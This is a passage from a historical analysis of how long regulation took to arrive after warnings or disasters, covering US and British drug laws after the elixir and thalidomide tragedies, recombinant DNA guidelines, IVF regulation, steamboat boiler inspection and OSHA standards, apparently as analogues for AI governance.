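Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs before the end of the year. The Senate passed it without debate on 5 May 1938, and a fuller House version became part of the main bill, which Roosevelt signed on 25 June. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" would borrow this section on new drugs. A company with a new drug had to send the government its safety tests, the ingredients, a description of how it made the drug, samples and the proposed label. It could start selling after 60 days unless the Secretary of Agriculture refused or extended the period, to 180 days at most. He could refuse if the tests were inadequate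 or showed that the drug was unsafe, or if he had too little information to tell. The section took effect the day Roosevelt signed the Act, a year before most of the other provisions.

The older parts of the bill were useful too. They banned drugs that were dangerous when people followed the label, required directions and warnings, removed the need to prove an intent to deceive, allowed the FDA to inspect factories and seek injunctions, and extended the law to cosmetics and medical devices. In 1937 they would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the bottles, but they would not necessarily have saved anyone. Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed the bill earlier.

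### Whether the deaths produced the law

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin use the 1938 Act to examine the idea, which they call a commonplace among scholars, that new regulation follows crises. They quote the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg's summary of this "tragedy narrative", in which "public opinion becomes energized by some dramatic event" and the outcry pushes politicians to act. The narrative is an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries obtain the regulation that suits them.

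The bill was already close to passing when the first reports came from Tulsa, so the fact that Roosevelt signed the Act eight and a half months later supports the tragedy narrative less than it seems to. The Senate had approved the bill in March 1937, and Ballentine, who wrote for the FDA's magazine, says that most of the arguments had been resolved by that year. The quarrel over advertising, which had killed the bill in 1936, ended for reasons that had little to do with the elixir. A separate bill to strengthen the Federal Trade Commission had also passed the Senate in March 1937, and a year later Congress used it to give the commission control of drug advertising. Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. Without the deaths, it might well have passed in 1938 or 1939, though probably without the section on new drugs. There is much better evidence that the deaths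 changed what the law contained than that they changed when it passed.

It is also unclear whether public opinion got the Act passed. The FDA's official history, *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, credits a "public outcry" with reshaping the bill and getting it through Congress, but Cavers, writing within months of the events, remembered hardly any public interest. In five years the *New York Times* had apparently put the bill on its front page once, after a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after Roosevelt signed the Act, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's progress. Women's organisations did campaign hard, and ACSH, an American advocacy group, notes that mothers of victims wrote to the President. This suggests that the pressure came more from a small number of well-organised people than from a national outcry.

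The FDA's own account of the deaths probably mattered a good deal. Campbell told the public that the only remedy was a law requiring medicines to be safe before they went on sale. He reminded people that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding patients for years, and warned that such deaths would continue. People could have drawn other lessons from the disaster. They could have blamed one company's negligence and demanded heavier fines, or asked only that labels list every ingredient, since Massengill's label had not mentioned the solvent. They could also have praised private vigilance, because the AMA broke the story, as Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* points out.

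Both houses of Congress then asked the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department included the FDA, for a report. According to *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015), the report presented the deaths as avoidable and became the basis for redrafting the bill. The report included a letter from Maisie Nidiffer about the death of her six-year-old daughter Joan, with a photograph of the girl. Gaw writes that most of the victims were children, but by Akst's count two thirds were adults, so the photograph may have shaped how people remember the disaster.

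The FDA had practised this kind of persuasion since 1933. The law forbade it to spend public money on lobbying Congress, so it put together an exhibition of harmful and worthless products that it could not remove from sale. A journalist named the exhibition the Chamber of Horrors. Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter on the FDA's staff, published a book with almost the same title. According to a story in Lamb's papers, which Junod repeats but warns may not be true, someone spread a rumour of a Shirley Temple film about the elixir, which infuriated one hostile senator.

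The FDA's influence is hard to separate from the nature of the disaster. Dinitrophenol had killed people without leading to a rule on new drugs, even though the same officials knew about it and had a bill before Congress. But its victims died over several years, while the elixir killed more than a hundred people within weeks and left no doubt about the cause. Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the story. Ballentine and Junod both worked for the FDA, and Cavers had helped write the bill.

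### Thalidomide in three countries

Thalidomide allows a better test, because one drug caused similar injuries in several countries at about the same time. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe birth defects, often malformed arms and legs. Grünenthal withdrew it at the end of November 1961, and the British distributor followed in December. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a doctor at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence of safety. The 1938 Act let her do this, but it did not stop the company from giving the drug to American doctors for "experimental" use.

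| Country | Response | Date | Time since the German withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Drug Amendments | October 1962 | about 10 months |
| Britain | Voluntary Committee on Safety of Drugs | June 1963 | about 1½ years |
| Britain | Medicines Act | October 1968 | almost 7 years |
| West Germany | Medicines Act | August 1976 | almost 15 years |

Governments acted more slowly where thalidomide did more harm. The drug injured thousands of children in West Germany, which acted last, and hundreds in Britain, but the United States, which acted first, had fewer than twenty known cases.

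The usual explanation for American speed is that a bill was already before Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1959 and had introduced the bill in April 1961. It was in trouble by the summer of 1962, but on 15 July the *Washington Post* reported what Kelsey had done, and President Kennedy signed a revised version twelve weeks later. But the Americans also had much less to do than the Europeans. They already had an agency that reviewed new drugs and a law they could amend, while Britain and West Germany had to create a system of review, which had taken the United States five years in the 1930s.

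Britain had no general requirement to test medicines before sale. Social Audit quotes Richard Crossman, the Labour opposition's health spokesman, as saying in 1963 that Parliament and the public "suddenly woke up to the fact". The government first set up a committee of experts under Sir Derrick Dunlop, which had no legal powers. The drug companies' associations promised that their members would not test a new drug on patients or sell it against the committee's advice. A law took much longer. In May 1965 the Labour government appointed the Sainsbury Committee to look into the industry's dealings with the National Health Service. The committee reported in September 1967, and Parliament passed the Medicines Act a year later.

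*Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Ceccoli, 2002) attributes the difference to relations between business and government. British officials had long relied on informal agreements with industry, while Americans used central controls backed by law. On this view, Britain did not urgently need a statute because companies would keep their promises. Abraham and Davis (2006) are more critical, describing a "culture of reluctant regulation" in which officials went on trusting manufacturers' claims after thalidomide. They link this culture to the later disaster over practolol, a heart drug. The two explanations are compatible, since the same trust could make a voluntary scheme possible and leave it too lenient.

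How long Britain's mandate stage lasted depends on whether such a promise counts as a binding condition. Strictly, it does not, because a company could have broken it without penalty, so the stage lasted until 1968. In practice, the committee was reviewing new drugs by 1964. The Office of Health Economics, which the drug industry had founded, wrote in its introduction to a study by Hartley and Maynard (1982) that the voluntary scheme had operated effectively, and the study discussed returning to it. Ceccoli cites estimates that the change to legal licences added three to six months to the processing time for an application, but these estimates do not show whether patients were safer.

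West Germany is the hardest case for the view that tragedies produce medicines laws. Its parliament had passed a medicines law in May 1961, six months before Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide. The law required companies to register new medicines, but not to satisfy the government that they were safe. A 1964 amendment added a written assurance that the company had tested the drug properly. Politicians may have been unwilling to start again on a law they had only just finished, much as Americans had been after 1906. When parliament required official approval in 1976, it was also carrying out a 1965 European directive that required member states to authorise medicines before sale, so it is hard to credit the law mainly to a disaster fifteen years earlier.

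### What the waiting bills changed

Congress took about eight months to pass a law after the St Louis deaths, when no bill was pending, and about as long after the elixir deaths, when it had already debated a bill for years. This comparison somewhat understates how much the earlier bill helped. The 1902 Act covered only a few laboratories, and Congress could hardly have written and passed a law on all food, drugs and cosmetics in eight months without the earlier bill. But the section written in response to the elixir deaths did not depend on that bill. Copeland produced it within weeks, and the Senate passed it separately.

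Attaching the safety-testing requirement to the main bill may even have put it at risk. In May 1938 the House was considering a version that let any federal district court block the government's rules on food and drugs, as the apple growers wanted. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, told Congress that it would be better to keep the 1906 Act than to pass the bill in that form. Negotiators from the two houses softened the provision in June. If they had failed, the dispute with the apple growers might have delayed the safety testing of medicines. The deaths helped to pass many reforms in the waiting bill that were unrelated to testing new drugs. It is less clear how much the bill contributed to the response to the disaster.

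Bills can also wait for decades without an occasion to pass, and these are easy to forget. In the United States, food and drug bills failed repeatedly for 27 years before one passed in 1906. *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*, a history of drug safety, describes a 1914 proposal for a British medicines regulator. The government abandoned it, and Parliament did not create a licensing system until 54 years later. According to the same study, acting on this and other early warnings would probably not have entirely prevented the thalidomide disaster. Legislatures always have many unfinished bills, so when a disaster happens, there will often be one that more or less fits. To show that drafting ahead saves time, one would need to compare disasters for which a suitable bill already existed with those for which none did, and the American drug laws provide only one clear example of a disaster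 without such a bill.

The people who draft a bill early may also be trying to solve a different problem. Kefauver was mainly concerned that drugs cost too much and companies made too much money. Congress removed his price measures but kept a requirement that companies prove their drugs worked. As *New Rules for New Drugs* points out, thalidomide's effectiveness had never been in question. Two writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the FDA, argue that the changes after thalidomide were mainly about effectiveness and hardly about safety.

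That is somewhat unfair to the 1962 law, which required the FDA to approve a new drug before it went on sale. Previously, a drug could be sold if the FDA failed to object in time. The law also gave the FDA more control over trials on patients, which had been the real gap in the American case. According to an older Cato Institute article, nobody had effectively supervised such trials before 1962. The article also notes that the FDA had already considered effectiveness to some extent when it judged safety, because it could not otherwise have allowed useful but risky drugs such as insulin.

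Still, the new requirement was a large change, and it came from Kefauver's bill. By the 1970s researchers were finding that some new medicines reached patients later in the United States than in Britain, and most later studies found that this "drug lag" lasted until at least the mid-1990s. Ceccoli attributes the lag to differences in how the two countries regulated medicines, and sees the clearest difference in how they decided whether a drug worked.

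## Rules made before any disaster: recombinant DNA and IVF

Most of the drug laws followed deaths or injuries, but recombinant DNA research and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) had caused no disaster when their first rules appeared. In recombinant DNA research, scientists join DNA from different organisms and put it into a living cell. In IVF, doctors fertilise a human egg outside the body. The American rules on recombinant DNA took about two years and never became a statute. Britain put its IVF rules into a statute, but a regulator with legal powers did not start work until thirteen years after the first IVF birth.

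### From a letter to the Asilomar meeting

By 1973, American biologists could cut and rejoin pieces of DNA and have the bacterium *E. coli* copy the result. Scientists at a conference that summer worried about the possible consequences and asked the National Academy of Sciences to study them. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the request in *Science* in September.

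The academy's committee replied in the same journal on 26 July 1974 with a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so an escaped gene might spread. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

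The eleven signers wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", so their letter only half meets the definition of a first serious warning. They could show that foreign genes would survive and work in *E. coli*, but nobody could show that this had hurt anyone. Two of the signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had done some of the pioneering experiments. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reports that university and industrial laboratories all observed the pause, though his source is a later article by Paul Berg, who had chaired the committee.

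The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 140 people came, including lawyers, journalists and officials. They agreed that most of the research should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The levels in the table come from *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

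| Risk | Main precautions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets | DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, weakened bacteria | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals |
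| High | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Some work with disease-causing organisms |
| Too high for now | None thought adequate | Toxin genes, DNA from the most dangerous microbes |

Many of these precautions already existed, which probably helped. The lowest level followed the ordinary practice of clinical laboratories, and the highest used facilities designed for very infectious microbes. The newer idea was to breed bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The participants expected such strains soon, but Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama did not produce a suitable *E. coli* until 1976.

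NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974. The committee turned the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines, which NIH issued on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter in *Science*. Scientists with NIH grants had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their funding, and their universities had to set up committees to oversee the work.

### Why two years were enough

NIH did not need a new law, because it could set conditions on its grants. Few laboratories were involved, and most were in universities and depended on those grants. The mandate and set-up stages almost merged, because NIH's power came from requiring grantees to promise to follow the standards its committee was writing.

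The pause also made delay a problem for the researchers themselves. Biologists who had agreed to stop their experiments could not restart them until somebody produced rules, so the people who knew most about the technology wanted rules soon. Asbestos manufacturers, by contrast, could keep selling while officials discussed the dangers of dust. The biologists' incentive to get rules may have mattered more than the number of laboratories. The research also had no practical application yet, as Berg and colleagues noted, so no company had sales to protect.

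### What the NIH guidelines lacked

The guidelines had no statutory force, and a company that took no federal money could ignore them. Boyer had co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology firms, in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. Companies generally said they would comply, but NIH had no inspectors to check whether they did. Even at universities, it relied on the local committees.

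In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to fill these gaps. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a federal commission to regulate the research, and Representative Paul Rogers wanted to extend the guidelines to everyone. Many biologists lobbied against new legislation, and they could point to newer evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn, and none of the bills became law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already made the guidelines binding on everyone within its limits in February 1977.

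Grant conditions had some force. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, tried gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. It could not have imposed that penalty on a researcher without NIH grants. If working oversight has to include private companies, the American lag was about twelve years instead of two, lasting from the 1974 letter until 1986, when the White House divided responsibility for biotechnology products among existing agencies under existing laws.

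### IVF and the threat of a ban

Robert Edwards, the physiologist who developed IVF with the surgeon Patrick Steptoe, raised its legal and ethical problems early. In 1971 he and the lawyer David Sharpe published a survey of its benefits, its risks and possible ways to regulate it. According to the history *Robert Edwards*, the medical establishment and the government mostly avoided the ethical debate until July 1978, when Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in Oldham. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to study the subject. Its report of July 1984 recommended creating a statutory authority to license treatment and embryo research, and allowing research only in an embryo's first 14 days. Until about day 14, nobody can tell which cells will form the fetus and which will form the placenta.

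Theodosiou and Johnson (2011) found in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* that most of the peers and MPs who spoke on the report that autumn firmly opposed embryo research. According to an internal memo at the Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder of medical science, the minister responsible was worried about pressure for a moratorium. He was thought likely to ask the council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists to arrange voluntary regulation, which the council was already considering. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban the use of embryos except to help a woman become pregnant. The council and the Royal College founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March, while Parliament was still considering the bill, which later ran out of time.

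The motive was therefore at least partly defensive, but the authority did vet applicants. The archive catalogue AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority* describes how clinics and researchers applied for licences, and how members normally visited a centre before deciding. Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament's proceedings, puts the cost of the authority's first year at only £82,000.

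The authority had no legal power to stop anyone. As late as April 1990, Kenneth Clarke, the Health Secretary, told MPs that the law left each researcher to decide how long to study an embryo and for what purpose. In the same speech, he said that the researchers were content with the 14-day limit (Hansard, 1990).

### Six years to an Act

Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, more than six years after Warnock reported. Clarke said that nobody in 1982 had expected such a delay, though he thought the extra time had improved the bill. Parliament acted on another part of the same report within a year, banning commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985, so technical difficulty does not explain the delay very well. Clarke said, according to Hansard, that everyone agreed on the surrogacy ban. Embryo research was more divisive, and many people thought it amounted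 to killing.

Ministers eventually wrote a bill that left the decision to Parliament. It contained two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and the other allowing it under licence, and members could vote as they liked. Lord Mackay, the Lord Chancellor, explained in Hansard (1989) that the new regulator would control infertility treatment and embryo storage whichever clause passed. Opponents of research could therefore support the regulator and still vote for the ban.

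The years of argument also changed the outcome. If Parliament had legislated in early 1985, it would probably have banned embryo research. In a poll that year, support for the research rose from 32 to 51 per cent when the question specified that it would help eliminate genetic diseases. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the threat of a ban pushed scientists to work on testing embryos for such diseases, an idea most of them had neglected. A London team announced the first pregnancy from this method five days before the decisive Commons vote in April 1990, when MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research.

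### What the voluntary body passed on

The new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), took full powers on 1 August 1991. Its history, *IVF regulation ensuring safe and ethical treatment*, describes the voluntary period as an interim in which responsibility was "delegated" to the earlier body. Lord Mackay, however, said the HFEA would be "in no sense" a direct descendant of that voluntary body, because it would have different members and broader powers. He still expected it to draw on the earlier body's experience.

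That experience was mostly practical. For six years the voluntary body had tested a licensing system for both treatment and research, with applications and visits, and clinics had become used to it. Its annual reports listed the approved centres (Hansard, 1989), so the HFEA did not have to find them itself. The voluntary body kept working until the handover. The Act added criminal penalties for working without a licence. The government had planned for the HFEA's chair and at least half its members to come from outside medicine and embryo science.

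Setting up the regulator took nine months from the Act, including a public consultation on a code of practice in March (Hansard, 1991). The voluntary body probably saved some time, but the government had also published detailed proposals in 1987, and the two effects are hard to separate.

The voluntary body may have helped more in the argument over whether to allow research at all. In a January 1988 debate on those proposals, Lord Ennals praised scientists for acting responsibly under voluntary control. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff in IVF clinics, argues that creating the HFEA was crucial to passing the Act because it made research publicly accountable. Scientists who wanted to continue their research had a reason to want a regulator, somewhat as American airlines did in the 1920s.

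There is little sign that the voluntary scheme brought the law forward. The Act came five years and eight months after the scheme began, a similar gap to the five years and four months between Britain's earlier voluntary committee on drug safety and the Medicines Act. A scheme that works tolerably well can make legislation look less urgent. However, the voluntary authority was among the roughly 70 per cent of respondents to a government consultation who favoured an independent statutory body, while only 3 per cent preferred voluntary control (Hansard, 1988).

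### Whether others could copy these cases

Both fields were small. IVF had produced well over a thousand British babies by early 1988, but that had taken almost ten years, and an authority costing £82,000 a year could not have inspected the factories of a large industry. Supporters of early action can reply that the fields were small because they were new, and that regulators should act while a field is new. NIH would have faced a much stronger industry if it had waited five years. This reply is fair for technologies whose dangers can be foreseen in the laboratory, but factories were already spinning asbestos by the time anyone had evidence that it was harmful.

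The feared recombinant DNA accident never happened, so the record cannot show that the guidelines prevented anything. NIH began to relax them within three years and had dropped most of the restrictions by the early 1980s. No disaster followed, so the original danger was probably small. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was campaigning against the restrictions by 1977. But the Asilomar participants had said that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected, and that precautions should start strict and change with the evidence. The pause lasted seven months and stopped only certain experiments. If governments act before a disaster, some of their rules will prove unnecessary, so it matters a good deal whether they can withdraw them.

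Critics also say that Asilomar left out security, ethics and the public. The summary statement supports them on the first two points, since it covers accidental harm but not weapons or altering human genes. Five Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a secret programme to make biological weapons through genetic engineering. As for the public, the journalists could report the discussion, and residents of Cambridge later reviewed the research for their city council, but biologists had set the agenda. Defenders think the narrow agenda made agreement possible. The British case gives them some support, because Warnock's committee took on the ethics directly and the regulator did not have its powers for another seven years. The critics seem right about what was missing, and leaving it out probably helped the Americans move so quickly.

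*Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* calls for fundamental reform of Britain's 1990 Act because technology and attitudes have changed. However, it finds that some of Warnock's proposals, such as counselling, matter more now than when they were made.

A voluntary pause has also failed in a closely related field. After CRISPR-Cas9 gave scientists a more precise tool for editing genes, they called in 2015 for a halt to editing embryos that would become children. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited such embryos. He had broken Chinese regulations and later received a three-year prison sentence. The tool was widely available by then, and no single funder had the power over its users that NIH had over recombinant DNA researchers in 1976. Vermeer considers the case a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew about the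 work and did not stop it.

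## From a law to standards and inspectors: steamboats and workplaces

Britain's IVF regulator took over from a voluntary body that had licensed clinics for six years, but America's first steamboat inspectors had no such body to build on. In 1838 Congress told them to examine boilers without giving them a test to use. They did little good until a second Act, in 1852, supplied a test, a pressure limit and salaries. Both Acts covered the same kind of machine on the same rivers, so comparing them shows fairly directly how much the set-up stage matters. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, adopted hundreds of ready-made requirements within weeks of starting work in 1971, but could then hardly change them.

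### Exploding boilers

Steamboats began carrying paying passengers on the Hudson in 1807. The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened aboard the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio, in June 1816, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology. Philadelphia's councils later asked a committee of scientists and engineers to investigate the danger. The committee could not explain why boilers exploded, but it recommended pressure tests and two safety valves on each boiler, one of them locked. (A safety valve releases steam when the pressure gets too high, and crews sometimes held it shut to get more power.) The state legislature did nothing. The committee's report is probably the best choice for the first serious warning, although its date is uncertain. *The Future Of An Explosion* dates it to 1817, but *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008),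 a study of the steamboat inspectors, dates it to 1824.

In May 1824, after the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, the House of Representatives took up a proposal to look into banning high-pressure steam on boats. A committee produced a bill, but the House ran out of time to consider it. According to Bernhardt, the committee copied its recommendations from a British parliamentary report of 1817. The recommendations included licences for boats, pressure tests, a second safety valve, and boilers made of copper or wrought iron instead of cast iron. The committee had therefore recommended several of the main measures of the 1852 Act 28 years earlier.

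Western steamboats depended on high-pressure engines, which were light and cheap and could produce a burst of power against a strong current. A boat that lost power might hit the rocks or another boat, so engineers had a safety reason for wanting to control the pressure themselves. Alabama required inspections from 1826 and several other states followed, but a boat on the lower Mississippi might pass through ten states, and none could enforce its rules beyond its borders.

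### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. That May, the House instructed Samuel Ingham, the Treasury Secretary, to investigate, and the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, began its own inquiry into explosions. The Institute's committee could not afford experiments and planned to send questionnaires instead. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper in August and offered to pay for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist, drew up a list of them and priced them at about $1,500. Historians generally regard Ingham's funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

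People who worked with boilers had several theories about the explosions. One was that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. Another was that when the water ran low and the bare metal became red hot, any fresh water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. Bache's group tested these ideas with a small glass boiler, which let them watch the water, and an iron one three feet long. They showed that the water did not break down. When they injected water into hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and the more water they added, the further it fell.

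The group also blew up boilers in a quarry outside the city. It burst one by raising the pressure slowly, though western boatmen believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. Meanwhile Walter Johnson, a chemist, led a second group that built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures. The work took almost seven years. The Institute published its findings in 1836 and 1837 and recommended a system of inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules.

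### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

The Senate passed a steamboat bill early in 1838, at President Van Buren's urging, but the House did not act until the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati on 25 April and killed about 150 people. Van Buren signed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on 7 July, ten weeks after the explosion. The Act left out almost all of the Institute's technical advice, which had been in print for more than a year. Congress included much more of it in the amending Act of August 1852.

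| | 1838 Act | 1852 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed inspectors | The local federal judge, when an owner applied | Local officials, with the Treasury's approval, under nine supervisors appointed by the President |
| Who paid them | The owner, $5 per inspection | The Treasury, by fixed salary |
| Boiler test | None specified | Yearly water-pressure test, at one and a half times working pressure for high-pressure boilers |
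| Pressure limit | None | 110 pounds per square inch for a standard new boiler |
| Boiler plates | No standard | Stamped wrought iron, a quarter of an inch thick on a standard boiler |
| Engineers | Owners had to hire "skilful" ones | Inspectors examined and licensed them every year |

The inspectors of 1838 had a strong reason to approve every boat, because the owner's fee was their only pay for the work. They had to certify that in their opinion a boiler was sound, but the Act did not specify how to form that opinion, and looking at a boiler reveals little about its strength. Congress relied more on punishment. A court had to treat an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and a crew member whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

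The 1852 test was simple. Inspectors filled a boiler with water and pumped in more until it reached the test pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would crack or leak without exploding. The pressure limit depended on how much stress the metal could bear. In a cylindrical boiler the stress is roughly

stress = pD / 2t,

where p is the steam pressure, D the diameter and t the thickness of the plate. The Act's standard boiler was 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates, so at 110 pounds per square inch the stress was 110 × 42 / 0.5 = 9,240 pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron broke at about 50,000, which left a wide margin for rivet holes, rust and overheating. Inspectors had to set a limit for every other high-pressure boiler by comparing its strength with this standard.

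Set-up took four months. The supervising inspectors first met in October 1852, and the rules took effect on the western rivers on 1 January 1853. Bernhardt reports that in their first three months the inspectors at Louisville certified 72 vessels and licensed 176 pilots and 263 engineers and assistants. It helped that Congress had written the main standards into the Act, and that the French had used the pressure test for years. Engineers' associations also helped. They had wanted examinations for their trade since the early 1840s, and they supplied many of the local inspectors. The lag from 1817 was about 36 years. The 1838 Act, which would shorten the lag to 21 years, does not meet the definition of working oversight because its inspectors had no test or standard.

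Enforcement after 1852 was lax. According to Bernhardt, inspectors were satisfied if western boats stayed below 170 pounds per square inch. After a new president took office in 1853, the Treasury replaced the supervisors of five of the nine districts within about two years. Engineers complained that one of the new supervisors could not start or stop an engine. The Treasury also promoted the Evans safety guard, an alarm that went off when a plug of soft metal melted in an overheated boiler. By 1855 the Treasury had put the guard on hundreds of boats, but engineers hated it, and it was out of use by the early 1860s. The guard came out of the Franklin Institute's research on such metals, so that research did not always lead to good rules.

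The stronger law also covered fewer boats. In 1841 a federal court in New York had ruled in *United States v. Jackson* that the first Act applied even to ferries, but the 1852 law exempted ferries and tugs from its inspections. An engineer who had helped to get the law passed explained why in a letter that Scientific American printed in August 1853 as *The New Steamboat Law*. The engineer wrote that the law's framers had wanted to include these boats but feared that opposition from the shipping magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt and others would defeat the whole bill.

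### How much the inspectors achieved

According to the same letter, no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since the law took effect in January. Such success fits the historian John G. Burke's account in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), in which the unregulated system failed and Congress learned to replace it. Burke thought that public anger and well-informed scientists and engineers had gradually overcome the belief that "the enlightened self-interest of an entrepreneur sufficed to guarantee public safety."

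In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1995) asked whether it had failed. Earlier historians had counted explosions and deaths from newspapers and government reports, but they did not know how far people had travelled. Langlois and colleagues divided counts that Denault had corrected using shipping directories by estimates of the distance passengers and crew had travelled on the western rivers. The averages below come from their yearly rates.

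| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–30 | 54 | 390 |
| 1831–38 | 20 | 208 |
| 1839–52 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

Explosion rates were lower after each Act than before it, but they were already falling, so Langlois and colleagues used a regression to separate each Act's effect from the long-term trend, allowing for the age of the boats and how crowded they were. After 1852, explosions were about 65 per cent less frequent than the trend predicted. The 1838 Act had no significant effect. When they reran the analysis as if the later Act had started in 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared. That makes it less likely that some earlier change caused the drop, though better pumps and gauges were spreading at about the same time, and eight years of data is not much.

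They then estimated that if the trend before 1852 had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual rate was 2.2 in both years, so boats were already safer in 1853 than they would have been in 1860 without the law. But the gap narrowed from more than fourfold to less than twofold, which suggests that part of the improvement would have come anyway.

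Burke and his critics disagree less than it appears. Between 1825 and 1852, travel on the western rivers grew about fortyfold, while the risk per mile fell by 90 per cent. The later study's figures work out at 4 explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1852. Newspaper readers were right that disasters were becoming more frequent, even though each passenger was much safer than before.

Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal inspection, but they have much less evidence for this. Their regression does not include a measure of research, and the rate of explosions had already fallen by more than half before the Franklin Institute published anything. They also report that the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report and that boatmen were still confused about the causes of explosions ten years later. The Commissioner of Patents did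 not publish 10,000 copies of long extracts until 1849.

Ordinary craftsmanship probably explains more of the early improvement than the research does. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat did. Shortly before 1852, for example, many owners fitted a separate pump, which boatmen called a "doctor", to keep the water level up. The research may have helped more by giving Congress something specific to require. The 1852 Act demanded an adequate water supply "whether such vessel is in motion or not", a requirement that made sense only to people who understood what happened in a boiler when the boat stopped.

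### Standards that existed before the law

The steamboat Acts did not apply to boilers on land. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote boiler rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code that many states and cities later made law. The code is a consensus standard, which is a technical standard agreed by an industry or professional body. Writing one is a preparatory step, because the standard is not binding unless a regulator makes it so.

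Congress relied on such standards when it passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in December 1970. For two years, the new agency, OSHA, could turn national consensus standards and existing federal standards into binding rules without consulting the public. Its powers began on 28 April 1971, and a month later it published its first large set of rules, including limits on about 400 airborne substances. Most of the limits came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional association. The government had already adopted that list for its contractors. Because OSHA did not have to write its own rules first, it could begin inspecting almost at once in every industry.

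Moving this quickly caused problems. The committees that wrote the standards had mostly meant them as advice, and some details looked absurd as law, such as a rule about the shape of toilet seats. Employers mocked these rules for years, and OSHA revoked more than 900 of them in 1978.

The limits that stayed proved a more serious problem. The hygienists kept revising their list, but the law still contained the 1968 version. After the two years ended, OSHA had to go through the same full procedure to change a limit as to create one. The Act did not require it to review old rules. The Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the vast majority of the consensus standards had not changed since OSHA adopted them.

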